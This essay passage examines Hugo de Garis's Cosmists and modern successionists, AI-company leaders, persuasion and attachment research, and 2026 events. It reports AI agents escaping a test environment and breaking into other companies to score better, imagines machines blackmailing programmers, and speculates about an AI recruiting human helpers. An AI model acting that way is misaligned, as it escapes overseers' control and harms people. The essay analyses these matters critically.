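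Prisco did discuss de Garis's war elsewhere, in an article that Abbott (2012) describes in *Transhumanism's Dark Side*. Prisco argued that the Cosmists wouldn't start the war because education and civilisation are making people gentler. He pictured the Cosmists leaving peacefully for the stars and keeping an embassy on Earth for any Terrans who changed their minds. His example of growing gentleness was our kindness to animals, but Abbott wasn't reassured and pointed out that we also run the largest meat industry in history.

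A more basic problem with the embassy is that, in de Garis's scenario, the Terrans attack because of what the Cosmists are building, regardless of whether the builders are nice. But Prisco did engage with the argument more than most of de Garis's readers did. He adopted the words "Cosmist" and "Terran", rejected the prediction and offered an alternative.

In 2008 Prisco and others launched the Order of Cosmic Engineers, which held its first meeting inside the online game World of Warcraft. Van Nedervelde (2008) presented it as an "unreligion" that would keep the wholesome social and ethical features of religions and leave out the harmful ones. In its prospectus, the Order invited people to fill the universe with "benign intelligence". The later steps of its plan included uploading minds and creating new universes. De Garis, by contrast, thinks nobody can promise that such intelligence will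 be benign.

The Order didn't last long. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Turing Church Timeline*, Prisco's Turing Church effectively succeeded it in 2010. The group met almost entirely online, had no fixed creed, and had 860 Facebook members in August 2019. It promised on its website that "we will go to the stars and find Gods, build Gods, become Gods". In de Garis's account of Cosmism, only building gods is essential, and he considered becoming gods a poor substitute.

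In *Minimalist, Open, Extensible Cosmism*, a talk to a "Modern Cosmism" meeting in New York, Prisco (2015) called his vision "essentially equivalent to religion". He suggested that advanced civilisations might resurrect the dead and make love and compassion into fundamental forces of the universe. The idea of resurrection resembles Nikolai Fedorov's, but the vision is very different from the Cosmism of *The Artilect War*.

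More recently, Prisco has come closer to de Garis. In *Q/A on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and effective accelerationism (e/acc)*, Prisco (2024) agreed with the scientist James Lovelock that digital life will replace us, and called this "a beautiful destiny". He wrote that "our cosmic destiny and duty comes before other things", a plainer statement of duty than any in de Garis's own texts. He also called the idea of controlling superintelligent machines in the long run ridiculous, and said that if anything they will control us.

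He doesn't accept the danger, however. He expects the machines to "take us with them", partly because they will contain components copied from human minds, and he thinks politicians and the media encourage fear of AI to control people. He therefore fits the definition of a Cosmist in de Garis's glossary, but isn't one in the full sense.

### The C in TESCREAL

Many people now meet the word "Cosmism" in the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, Cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym in 2023, according to *TESCREAL*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR. They argue that these ideologies overlap, grew out of twentieth-century eugenics and drive the race to build AGI.

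The C in TESCREAL refers to Goertzel's Cosmism, not de Garis's. In an interview with Midlane (2025) in *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*, Torres distinguished the original Russian form from a modern form that Goertzel introduced, and described the modern one as "transhumanism plus some other ideas". The main addition is that people should re-engineer the whole universe after re-engineering themselves. Torres didn't mention de Garis or his artilect war.

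Gebru and Torres are right that these circles overlapped. Goertzel had chaired Humanity+, the main transhumanist association, and had been director of research at Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. But Cosmism is probably the weakest entry in the TESCREAL acronym. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, complained that he was supposedly in league with cosmists though he had never met one. Even Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a long reply to the whole idea, gives Cosmism just one line and calls it a near-synonym for extropianism.

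Brennan mainly objects that Torres confuses the beliefs people hold with the assumptions behind their arguments. Republicans and Democrats both assume that voters should choose their leaders, but they disagree about almost everything else. Similarly, Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen both assume that AI could decide the future of life, but Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and Andreessen thinks that stopping it would cause deaths.

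This objection matters because Torres also accuses people in the movement of wanting humanity to end. The Center for Genetics and Society, summarising an interview, reports Torres's phrase "human extinctionist preferences". In April 2025 Torres wrote in Truthdig that powerful people in Silicon Valley regard humanity as a transitional species. Some of them do say this. But longtermists generally treat extinction as the worst possible outcome, because it would destroy an enormous future. A label that covers both longtermists and people who would welcome a machine successor is a poor guide to who would accept the bargain de Garis describes.

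### Successionists who didn't need de Garis

People who think it would be good for machines to replace humanity, at least under the right conditions, are sometimes called successionists. A Cosmist only has to accept the risk that this will happen.

Moravec set out his version before de Garis had published anything about artilects. In *Mind Children* (1988) he described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. In *Robot* (1999) he wrote that they could displace us from existence, that this didn't alarm him much, and that people ought to "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He also thought tame superintelligences could look after humans for a while, as some grown children look after their parents.

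The comparison with a family makes humanity's end sound more natural than it is, because parents grow old whether or not they have children, while a species has no fixed lifespan. If humanity died out, many of the people who died would be young and might feel they still had much to contribute.

The philosopher Eric Dietrich defends extinction more directly than anyone else here. In his 2007 essay *After The Humans Are Gone*, he argues that humans are a disaster for one another and for other species, and that we are causing a mass extinction. He thinks much of our worst behaviour, including rape and the abuse of stepchildren, comes from evolution, so education won't cure it. Art and science are worth saving, he says, but machines could carry them on. He therefore proposes that we build a race of machines with our virtues and without our vices, "and then we should exit, stage left".

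Dietrich considers at length the objection that machines raised on a purely scientific view of the world might never feel awe, and so might produce no art and no deep science. He replies that they would still run into the old problems of philosophy, such as why consciousness exists, and that these problems would make them wonder.

Dietrich treats evolved human tendencies as more fixed than they are. Historians estimate that murder rates in western Europe fell by more than 90% between the late Middle Ages and the twentieth century, and no change in human biology explains the drop. If engineers could build wise and gentle machines, the machines could help people behave better, so it's unclear why everyone would have to disappear. Dietrich also doesn't say how people would disappear or what should happen to those who refused.

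Dietrich might be more cautious than de Garis in practice, although his conclusion sounds more extreme. He would have humans go extinct only after they had built machines that were conscious and morally better than themselves. If de Garis is right that nobody can predict how an artilect will behave, nobody can know in advance that a machine will meet Dietrich's condition, and a consistent follower of Dietrich would have to join the Terrans. Dietrich doesn't mention de Garis in the essay.

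Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, is the most powerful person on the list, but his views are the hardest to assess because the evidence comes from other people. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark recalls hearing Page argue with Elon Musk at a party. He writes that Page called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution and accused Musk of being "specieist", meaning prejudiced in favour of his own species. Musk has given a similar account.

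Those remarks closely resemble de Garis's Cosmist chapter, but Tegmark also reports that Page thought the outcome almost certain to be good if people let digital minds be free. Like Prisco, Page may not believe in the danger. He doesn't appear to have published the argument himself, so there is no text to check for de Garis's influence.

Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which machines learn from rewards, and shared the 2024 Turing Award for it. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, he said that people should prepare for the succession from humanity to AI and shouldn't fear it. He quoted the passage from Moravec about displacement and bowing out, which clearly links his view to Moravec's without going through de Garis.

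Sutton argued to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that no government or shared outlook controls what humanity does, that researchers will work out how intelligence functions, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. From this he concluded that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable. He suggested that people should be proud of it, since the universe would be moving from beings that arise by copying to beings that arise by design.

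The pride doesn't follow from the four steps, which would be equally true if the successors were horrible. Sutton partly recognises this. He said that people can choose how to regard the change, and that changes ought to be voluntary. But the first step is that nobody is in charge, so it's hard to see who would make sure they were.

Two pseudonymous users of the social network X started the effective accelerationism (e/acc) movement in 2022. One turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded an AI hardware company. According to Prisco, the movement's followers reason that living things and economies are pockets of order that take in useful energy and give off waste heat, so they make the universe as a whole run down faster. They conclude that building larger and more intelligent systems obeys "the thermodynamic will of the universe".

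This does not work as a guide to conduct. The Sun increases the disorder of the universe far faster than all the data centres on Earth combined, but nobody thinks people have a duty to build more suns. Prisco does not fully agree with the movement. He finds it too indifferent to human hopes and suffering, and argues that because humans are part of the universe, their will is part of its will.

It's unclear whether e/acc accepts human extinction, since its leading texts disagree. Its founders wrote in 2022 that they had no particular allegiance to biology as the basis of intelligence and life. Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), probably the best-known statement of the movement's outlook, insists that the machines work for us. Prisco, who knows de Garis's work well, traces e/acc to the philosopher Nick Land, Italian futurism and the Extropians, but doesn't include de Garis among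 its sources.

Daniel Faggella, an American writer and entrepreneur, defines a "worthy successor" as a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly have it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. It would have to be conscious and able to keep developing new powers. In June 2025 he held a symposium on the subject at a mansion in San Francisco for about a hundred guests, some of them from AI companies.

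Faggella told *Wired*, which covered the event, that he wasn't advocating the destruction of humanity and, if anything, wanted AI to advance more slowly so that people could be sure of the direction. A patient Cosmist ought to agree with him. But his standard is difficult to apply, because nobody has a reliable test for machine consciousness and a machine that wanted power would have good reason to seem worthy.

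| | What they would welcome | Their conditions | Connection with de Garis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Robots as humanity's heirs | Support for humans "for a while" | Published first |
| Dietrich | Human extinction | Conscious machines that are morally better than people | None in his essay |
| Page, as others report | Digital life as the next step in evolution | Freedom for the machines | No text to check |
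| Sutton | Succession by AI or by augmented humans | Voluntary change | Quotes Moravec |
| e/acc | Intelligence spreading in any material | None that its followers share | Absent from Prisco's history |
| Faggella | A successor that governs the future | Consciousness, continued growth and slower progress | Sorts people into similar camps |

Faggella arranges opinions along a line from people who want to preserve humanity as it is to people who want intelligence to rise far beyond it. The resemblance to de Garis's division between Terrans and Cosmists suggests a connection, but anyone who thought about the question for long would probably draw a similar line.

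The table also suggests why de Garis had so few followers. Most of the people in it either promise humans something or expect the transition to go well, while de Garis offered awe and told his readers to expect billions of deaths.

### The church of AI

Way of the Future looked more like the institution that de Garis's scientific religion lacked. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on Google's self-driving cars, founded it in California to prepare for a godlike AI. The group registered with the American tax authorities as a religious organisation, according to Schradle's *In Algorithms We Trust*.

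In *Dürfen Maschinen denken (können)?*, a talk at a German Catholic festival, Wendland (2022) summarises the idea as engineers building a god, worshipping it, and making clear to it that they created it and expect something in return. Levandowski told *Wired* in 2017 that he wanted a peaceful transfer of control of the planet from humans to machines. He hoped the machine would treat people as respected elders.

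De Garis never promised believers that the machines would favour them. Levandowski's church treated worship more as a form of protection. It would appeal to somebody who expected machines to take over anyway and wanted to be on good terms with them, which is a different motive from wanting them to exist even at the risk of human extinction.

The church never had a sizable congregation. Levandowski closed it after about five years and gave its remaining funds, roughly $175,000, to a civil rights charity. In 2023 he announced that he was reviving it. Neither version is known to have drawn on de Garis.

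No organisation appears to have adopted de Garis's programme, which would mean campaigning for artilects while telling the public that they might kill everyone. The two "teams" on the 1999 website came closest, and he apparently ran both himself. The leading AI companies act like his Cosmists, in that several of their chiefs have signed a statement that AI carries a risk of human extinction and have kept building it. But they say they are building it for humanity's benefit and intend to keep the machines under control, which rules out artilects as de Garis defines them.

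## What the Cosmists show about people who would side with machines

De Garis expected companies and armies, not a movement, to do most of the early work of building artilects, for their own reasons. He thought believers would gather inside these organisations and would need one of their own only after governments had banned the work.

### Who joins

De Garis expects Cosmists to come mainly from industry, science and weapons research. He knew some industrialists from the World Economic Forum in Davos and was struck by their egos as well as their intelligence. He thinks the heads of artificial brain companies will have put "their very souls" into the machines and will stand to lose a fortune if the public turns against the technology. He therefore expects most of them to become Cosmists, though he allows that a few might turn Terran because of what they see at work. He expects scientists to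 join out of awe, and weapons researchers to be motivated at first by a duty to keep their country ahead.

De Garis also guesses that Cosmists will be more intelligent than average, because educated people are more open to the "big picture". Most people he met in youth hostels were graduates, and he took this as a sign that clever people are curious. But curious people aren't necessarily reckless, and in the Future of Life Institute's survey, the Americans who knew most about AI were the most eager to hold back.

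By the time of the war, de Garis's Cosmist leaders are "ruthless men" who would trade a billion lives for one artilect. He doesn't explain how somebody who set out to sell household robots becomes willing to make that trade. Self-interest more often leads people to deny a danger than to accept it. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, describes his own denial in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He loved his research, so for years he told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a solution in time. An industrialist who reasons this way will build dangerous machines, but isn't a Cosmist in the full sense.

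### Economic momentum

De Garis begins his economic momentum argument with loneliness. Many people live alone, so he expects a huge market for conversational computers, which he calls "talkies". A talkie would learn its owner's interests and become as familiar as a longtime husband or wife. Household robots would follow, and then teaching machines that tailor lessons to each pupil. Companies would spend much of the income on developing smarter models. Once millions of people earned their living from the industry, politicians could hardly stop it without wrecking the economy.

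De Garis expects the industrialists to defend their business by making the machines "warm and fuzzy" and promoting Cosmist arguments. He thinks they would avoid describing too vividly what artilects could become, because that would frighten the public.

He was right about the market for talkies. But a government could limit the intelligence of future machines and still let companies sell the ones they have, so most of the livelihoods would survive a ban on artilects. The main losers would be investors who had paid for future growth. Governments have also overruled large industries before. Many countries banned asbestos, and under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 they phased out most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which was easier because manufacturers could sell substitutes. A ban on artilects is therefore possible, though economic momentum makes it expensive and politicians may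 put it off for too long.

### Military momentum

De Garis thinks armies will be even harder to stop than companies. In 2001 he expected China's economy to overtake the American one before mid-century and the two countries to remain rivals for another 20 to 50 years. In his view, neither defence ministry could let the other get ahead in robot soldiers or in computers that plan wars. His precedent is the Soviet satellite Sputnik, which shocked the United States in 1957 and led it to set up DARPA, the agency that later funded much of American AI research.

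De Garis argues that if the public demanded an end to such work, governments would continue it in greater secrecy. Civilian researchers would move to weapons laboratories because the state would protect them there, at least "until the last minute?"

Generals, however, want weapons that obey, and artilects are by definition beyond control. Armies that understood this would try to build machines just short of artilects. But two rivals might both hurry towards that limit without knowing where it is. Rivalry therefore gives governments a reason to risk creating an artilect, even though it gives them no reason to want one.

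The history of biological weapons offers some support to both de Garis and his critics. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and three years later dozens of countries signed a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union also signed, then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how big it was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

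### How believers come to dominate a laboratory

De Garis describes two ways Cosmists could take over a weapons laboratory. Alarmed colleagues resign, and managers screen young applicants and prefer those with Cosmist opinions. He predicts that an alarmed researcher who stays and tries sabotage will do some temporary damage, stand trial for treason and be replaced by a Cosmist.

Resignations alone would raise the Cosmists' share of a laboratory's staff only slightly. Suppose a laboratory employs 1,000 people, of whom 100 are Cosmists, 300 are alarmed and 600 have no strong opinion. If all 300 alarmed people resign, the Cosmists' share rises to 14 per cent. Screening recruits could raise it much more. If the laboratory replaces a fifth of its staff each year, and half of the recruits are Cosmists, their share rises from 10 per cent to 37 per cent in five years. Resignations matter mainly because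 they remove the people who would have objected.

### After a ban

De Garis expects that once governments ban artilects, universities will dismiss known Cosmists and the authorities will spy on them at home. Some will move to countries that enforce the ban poorly. Eventually, he predicts, the leaders will form a secret society, and a few hundred members who pass its loyalty tests will leave for the asteroid colony. If the Terrans destroy the colony, younger believers will learn from its mistakes and start again, with more reason to hate the Terrans.

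Few groups of that size could keep such a secret for long. If each of 300 members has a one-in-1,000 chance of giving it away in any year, the chance that nobody does so for ten years is about 5 per cent. De Garis sees the problem, so he puts the colony on an asteroid, where members would have few outsiders to talk to. The Soviet programme lasted much longer with far more people, but a police state guarded it. Fugitive Cosmists would be safer with a sympathetic government than on an asteroid.

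De Garis is more convincing when he says that the idea would survive. Nobody can destroy every copy of a book, and each generation has people who like forbidden projects. But believers would also need advanced computer chips, which come from a chain of thousands of specialised suppliers that a few hundred people in hiding couldn't replace. A ban that controlled the chips could therefore prevent artilects from being built, even if many people were still Cosmists.

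### Three kinds of ally

People can knowingly help machines gain power over humanity for very different reasons. Some accept a risk for the sake of something they want ("risk-takers"), some would like machines to replace us ("successionists"), and some might side with an AI that already exists ("collaborators").

| | What they want | When they can act | What might stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-takers | Profit, knowledge, security or glory, preferably with humanity still alive | Before the machines exist | Evidence that the risk is too great, or rivals who also agree to stop |
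| Successionists | Machines in humanity's place | Before or after | Evidence that the machines would be poor successors |
| Collaborators | Victory for a particular AI, out of devotion, fear or hope of reward | Once that AI exists | Distrust of the AI, or a belief that it will lose |

De Garis's Cosmists include risk-takers and successionists. The leaders in his war chapter care so little about human survival that they are close to being successionists. The Cosmists work before any artilect exists, and no machine recruits them or gives them orders.

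Cosmists might not even help an artilect once they had built it. In the manuscript, the colonists keep the first artilects in secret rooms. De Garis suggests that artilects that wanted to leave might have to overcome the disapproval of their human "masters", who would fear for their own lives. His closest example of a collaborator is the person who removes the bomb from a machine in return for a cure for cancer. He also imagines machines that blackmail their programmers, but those programmers would be victims.

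De Garis probably left collaborators out because he was thinking of mature artilects, which would need almost no human help. A less advanced AI might be cleverer than most people and still depend on them for electricity, hardware and legal permission to operate. Human collaborators could be very useful to it at that stage.

### Machines that could recruit

De Garis imagined both talkies that people would love and people who would side with machines, but he never connected the two. In his account, talkies make money for the industry and alarm the Terrans. Researchers have since found reasons to think that talkies could also lead people to side with machines.

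Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate online against another person or a language model. When the model had a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political party, it was more persuasive in 64 per cent of the debates that weren't ties. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on almost 77,000 British adults. Extra training made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, but the methods that worked best also tended to make them less accurate.

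These people changed their minds somewhat about ordinary political questions. Neither team tested whether a model could persuade anyone to act against other people, which would presumably be much harder.

Affection may be more effective than argument at getting people to side with machines. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and so many users protested that it soon restored the model for paying customers. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and users campaigned again. Huiqian Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 of their posts in a study whose title quotes a plea not to "kill" the model. Some users relied on the model for their work, but others were attached to it as a companion.

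A few people have gone further. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez describes users who came to regard a chatbot character as a partner and then published writings on its behalf, including appeals for AI rights and texts meant to bring the same character back in other models. Lopez looked for these users in online forums, so the cases don't show how common such people are. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that around 0.15 per cent of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be about 1.2 million of the 800 million users it had then.

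Hardly any of these people knowingly side with machines against humanity. Most want to keep a friend and don't believe they are hurting anybody, and some have been misled by what the chatbot told them. But they did side with a model against the company that owned it, even though the model had no plan to recruit them. An AI with such a plan wouldn't need to persuade the average user. If one person in 100,000 would knowingly help it, it could find 8,000 helpers among 800 million users, many times the few hundred that de Garis thought would be enough to build artilects.

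### Builders who asked for a brake

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories included staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, as well as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) later gave the number of signatories as 1,324.

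A week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies to score better on a test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training its models.

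This looks like the accident that turns the public against the machines in de Garis's scenario, except that here some of the builders also asked for a slowdown. De Garis had partly expected this, since he thought a fair percentage of future brain builders would feel obliged to warn people, but he didn't expect the heads of the companies to join them.

The signatories weren't Terrans, because they didn't ask for a permanent ban. OpenAI supported the letter, but its statement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, placed the need to slow down "at some point in the future". A committed Cosmist would have reason to oppose the letter, because a working way to slow AI development might one day be used to stop artilects altogether. But the companies gave up very little by signing. Their support would be better evidence that they aren't Cosmists if they had accepted a real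 limit that hurt their business.

### Leaders who warn and keep building

De Garis wrongly expected industry leaders to play down what their machines might become. In September 2026 Altman and Amodei addressed the United Nations Security Council on the dangers of AI. Bengio, who spoke at the same meeting, says their speeches were very similar to his. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he complained that the companies admit their products could cause a catastrophe but say they are locked in a race to make them more powerful. Anthropic has also acknowledged existential risks in its share prospectus, according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI*.

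Frankness can be good for business, though de Garis assumed it would be bad. When a company warns that its product might overpower humanity, investors also hear that the product is powerful. A company that sells shares also has a legal reason to disclose serious risks, because investors can sue if it hides them. The warnings may well be sincere too, since several of these leaders had worried about AI long before they had shares to sell.

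Their openness makes them look more like Cosmists, because they can't claim ignorance of the danger. But they also call the danger a reason to slow down and don't say that an artilect would be worth it, which makes them look less like Cosmists. Altman told the Security Council, "We have a choice in front of us." Bengio replies that the chief executives don't act as if they believe that.

### Leaving or staying

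Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked for both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. In the announcement, reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Two days later, Joe Benton wrote about leaving Anthropic's safety team for METR, which evaluates AI systems independently. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition makes every company put too little effort into safety because falling behind is so damaging.

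On 8 October, Bengio published his call for safety-minded people to leave the companies. He concedes that staff have information and resources that outsiders lack. But he says safety work isn't slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He wants them to join groups such as LawZero, the non-profit he founded to design AI that people can control.

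If de Garis is right about resignations, Bengio's advice could leave the most dangerous projects to the people who worry least. It would still be good advice if those who left were hard to replace or could do more to protect humanity elsewhere. The case for staying depends on whether worried employees can change what a company does. If they only make its work look more responsible, the company loses little real opposition when they leave.

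De Garis imagined that alarmed researchers would leave and that those who stayed would be increasingly devoted to the machines. The resignations of 2026 don't fit this pattern neatly. After Coxon resigned, key people who stayed at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's warning, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026).

Coxon's explanation of why others stay is also missing from de Garis's list of motives. In an interview with *Time* that Bengio quotes, Coxon describes an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in which people accept that the race is happening and try to make their own part of it safe, though they think it may well end in disaster. These people help to build the machines but may wish that nobody were building them. De Garis treated inevitability as a reason why Cosmists would win, but believing in it can also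 lead people who aren't Cosmists to help build the machines.

### China and the Pentagon

Military rivalry has had much of the influence de Garis predicted. Willison reports that Amodei, in arguing about models that anyone can download, warned that authoritarian governments might build AI "more powerful than those built by the US". Bengio says American companies argue that China must not be the first to develop AI that improves itself. Each company also claims that it must beat its American competitors because only it would use the technology morally. Bengio rejects both arguments because, he says, neither country and none of the companies is ready to build such AI safely.

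The American government has also clashed with the companies building AI. After Anthropic refused to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their companies to resist similar pressure.

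De Garis was right that armies would push against limits on AI. But his view of weapons laboratories as "hotbeds" of Cosmism now seems less plausible, because the Pentagon can get what it wants from ordinary contractors, who only have to accept its terms, whatever they think about species dominance.

### Whether profit is enough

The companies' behaviour makes sense without any ideology. Their position resembles a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies would each get 3 points if both paused and 1 if both raced, while a company that raced alone would get 4 and its rival 0. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, getting 4 points instead of 3 if its rival pauses and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both therefore race and get 1 point each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get from a joint pause.

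The risk of extinction may not change their decision, because other people bear most of it. If a company's work adds one percentage point to the chance that everyone dies, it adds 80 million expected deaths. The chief executive's own chance of dying rises by only that one point, which a very ambitious person might accept for power and billions of dollars.

A builder with these motives would stop if every rival reliably stopped too, but a committed Cosmist would look for a way around any agreement to stop. Until such an agreement exists, it is hard to tell the two apart. The July letter suggests that many builders would welcome one, though they might feel differently once they had to give something up.

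Commercial motives don't explain some people's choices. A famous researcher could get rich in a safer field, and a founder who is already a billionaire doesn't need the money. Curiosity, fame and confidence in their own good intentions may keep such people working, as awe kept de Garis working. A few may be successionists. Their beliefs would matter most if a handful of people at a company had to decide whether to switch off a very profitable and possibly dangerous machine.

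This is good news for anyone who fears a Cosmist movement, but it isn't very reassuring about artilects. De Garis thought people would risk human extinction only if the idea of a machine god inspired them. The companies may take that risk for ordinary business reasons, in which case there would be no believers to argue with.

### Violence against the companies

On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco and then attacked OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was injured, according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026). Police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas. Federal prosecutors allege that he had travelled to the city to kill Altman (HSToday, *Texas Man Charged in Molotov Cocktail Attack on CEO Sam Altman's Home*, 2026). OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that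 he was carrying a document about "our impending extinction".

*The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that he has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson. It also describes a man who slipped into Anthropic's lobby five days after the attack and told a guard that an executive was going to be killed. Executives across the industry have been reconsidering their personal security. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in September protesters ransacked an AI laboratory and left graffiti calling on people to burn data centres.

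De Garis forecast sabotage, bodyguards and attacks on executives. This is one of his better predictions, and it has come true decades before he expected the artilect war. But his Terrans are an organised movement that can seize a government, and nothing in these incidents comes close to that. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that San Francisco police have looked for one possible accomplice of the Texan, a woman who telephoned his hotel. The Texan's mental health has also come up in the case, according to *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026).

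*'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) cites experts who put part of the blame for this extremism on people who promote AI as inevitable, because such talk can make others desperate. If the experts are right, de Garis's message was risky, since he told the public that stopping artilects might be impossible.

### Groups that accepted mass death

De Garis compares the Cosmists to early Muslims and to Crusaders, who fought for land and power as well as for God. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, is a closer match for people who would sacrifice humanity to something higher. In March 1995 its members released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground and killed at least 13 people. Their leader, Shoko Asahara, taught that the end of the world was near and that killing people could raise the victims' souls to a better state. The psychiatrist Robert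 Jay Lifton interviewed former members for *Destroying the World to Save It* (1999) and concluded that Aum had wanted to force the end of the world rather than wait for it.

Aum makes several parts of de Garis's story more believable. Its inner circle included people trained in physics, chemistry and medicine, so a scientific education doesn't prevent someone from joining such a project. Most of its roughly 10,000 followers in Japan knew nothing about the weapons. Successor groups still had some 1,600 members 25 years after the attack, despite constant police attention and the execution of Asahara and twelve others. That supports de Garis's claim that a belief can survive the destruction of its leaders.

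But Aum's members lived under the control of a guru who cut many of them off from their families, deprived them of sleep and gave some of them drugs. The Cosmists have no guru, and an engineer at an AI company can go home and read what the critics say. Asahara also offered his followers salvation, while de Garis offers Cosmists nothing after death. And Aum had a practical reason for the attack, which was to disrupt a police raid it expected.

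These differences suggest that few people would become Cosmists as devoted as Aum's members. But a Cosmist engineer wouldn't need that much devotion, so many more people could do the engineer's work than could carry out a massacre. Aum's members had to release poison among passengers they could see. An engineer who makes an AI system slightly more capable doesn't have to harm anyone that day, never meets a victim, and can hope until the end that everything will turn out well.

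Heaven's Gate, an American group, had beliefs that sound even more like Cosmism. Its members regarded the human body as a container and hoped to join what they called the "Evolutionary Level Above Human". In 1997, 39 of them killed themselves near San Diego because they believed a spacecraft would collect them, but they didn't kill anybody else. People can therefore act on the belief that humanity is a primitive stage without risking other people's lives, but de Garis's Cosmists can't, because an artilect would endanger everyone.

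Aum and Heaven's Gate are well known because people died. They show that educated people can come to accept mass death, but not how often this happens, since many other groups have expected the world to end and harmed nobody.
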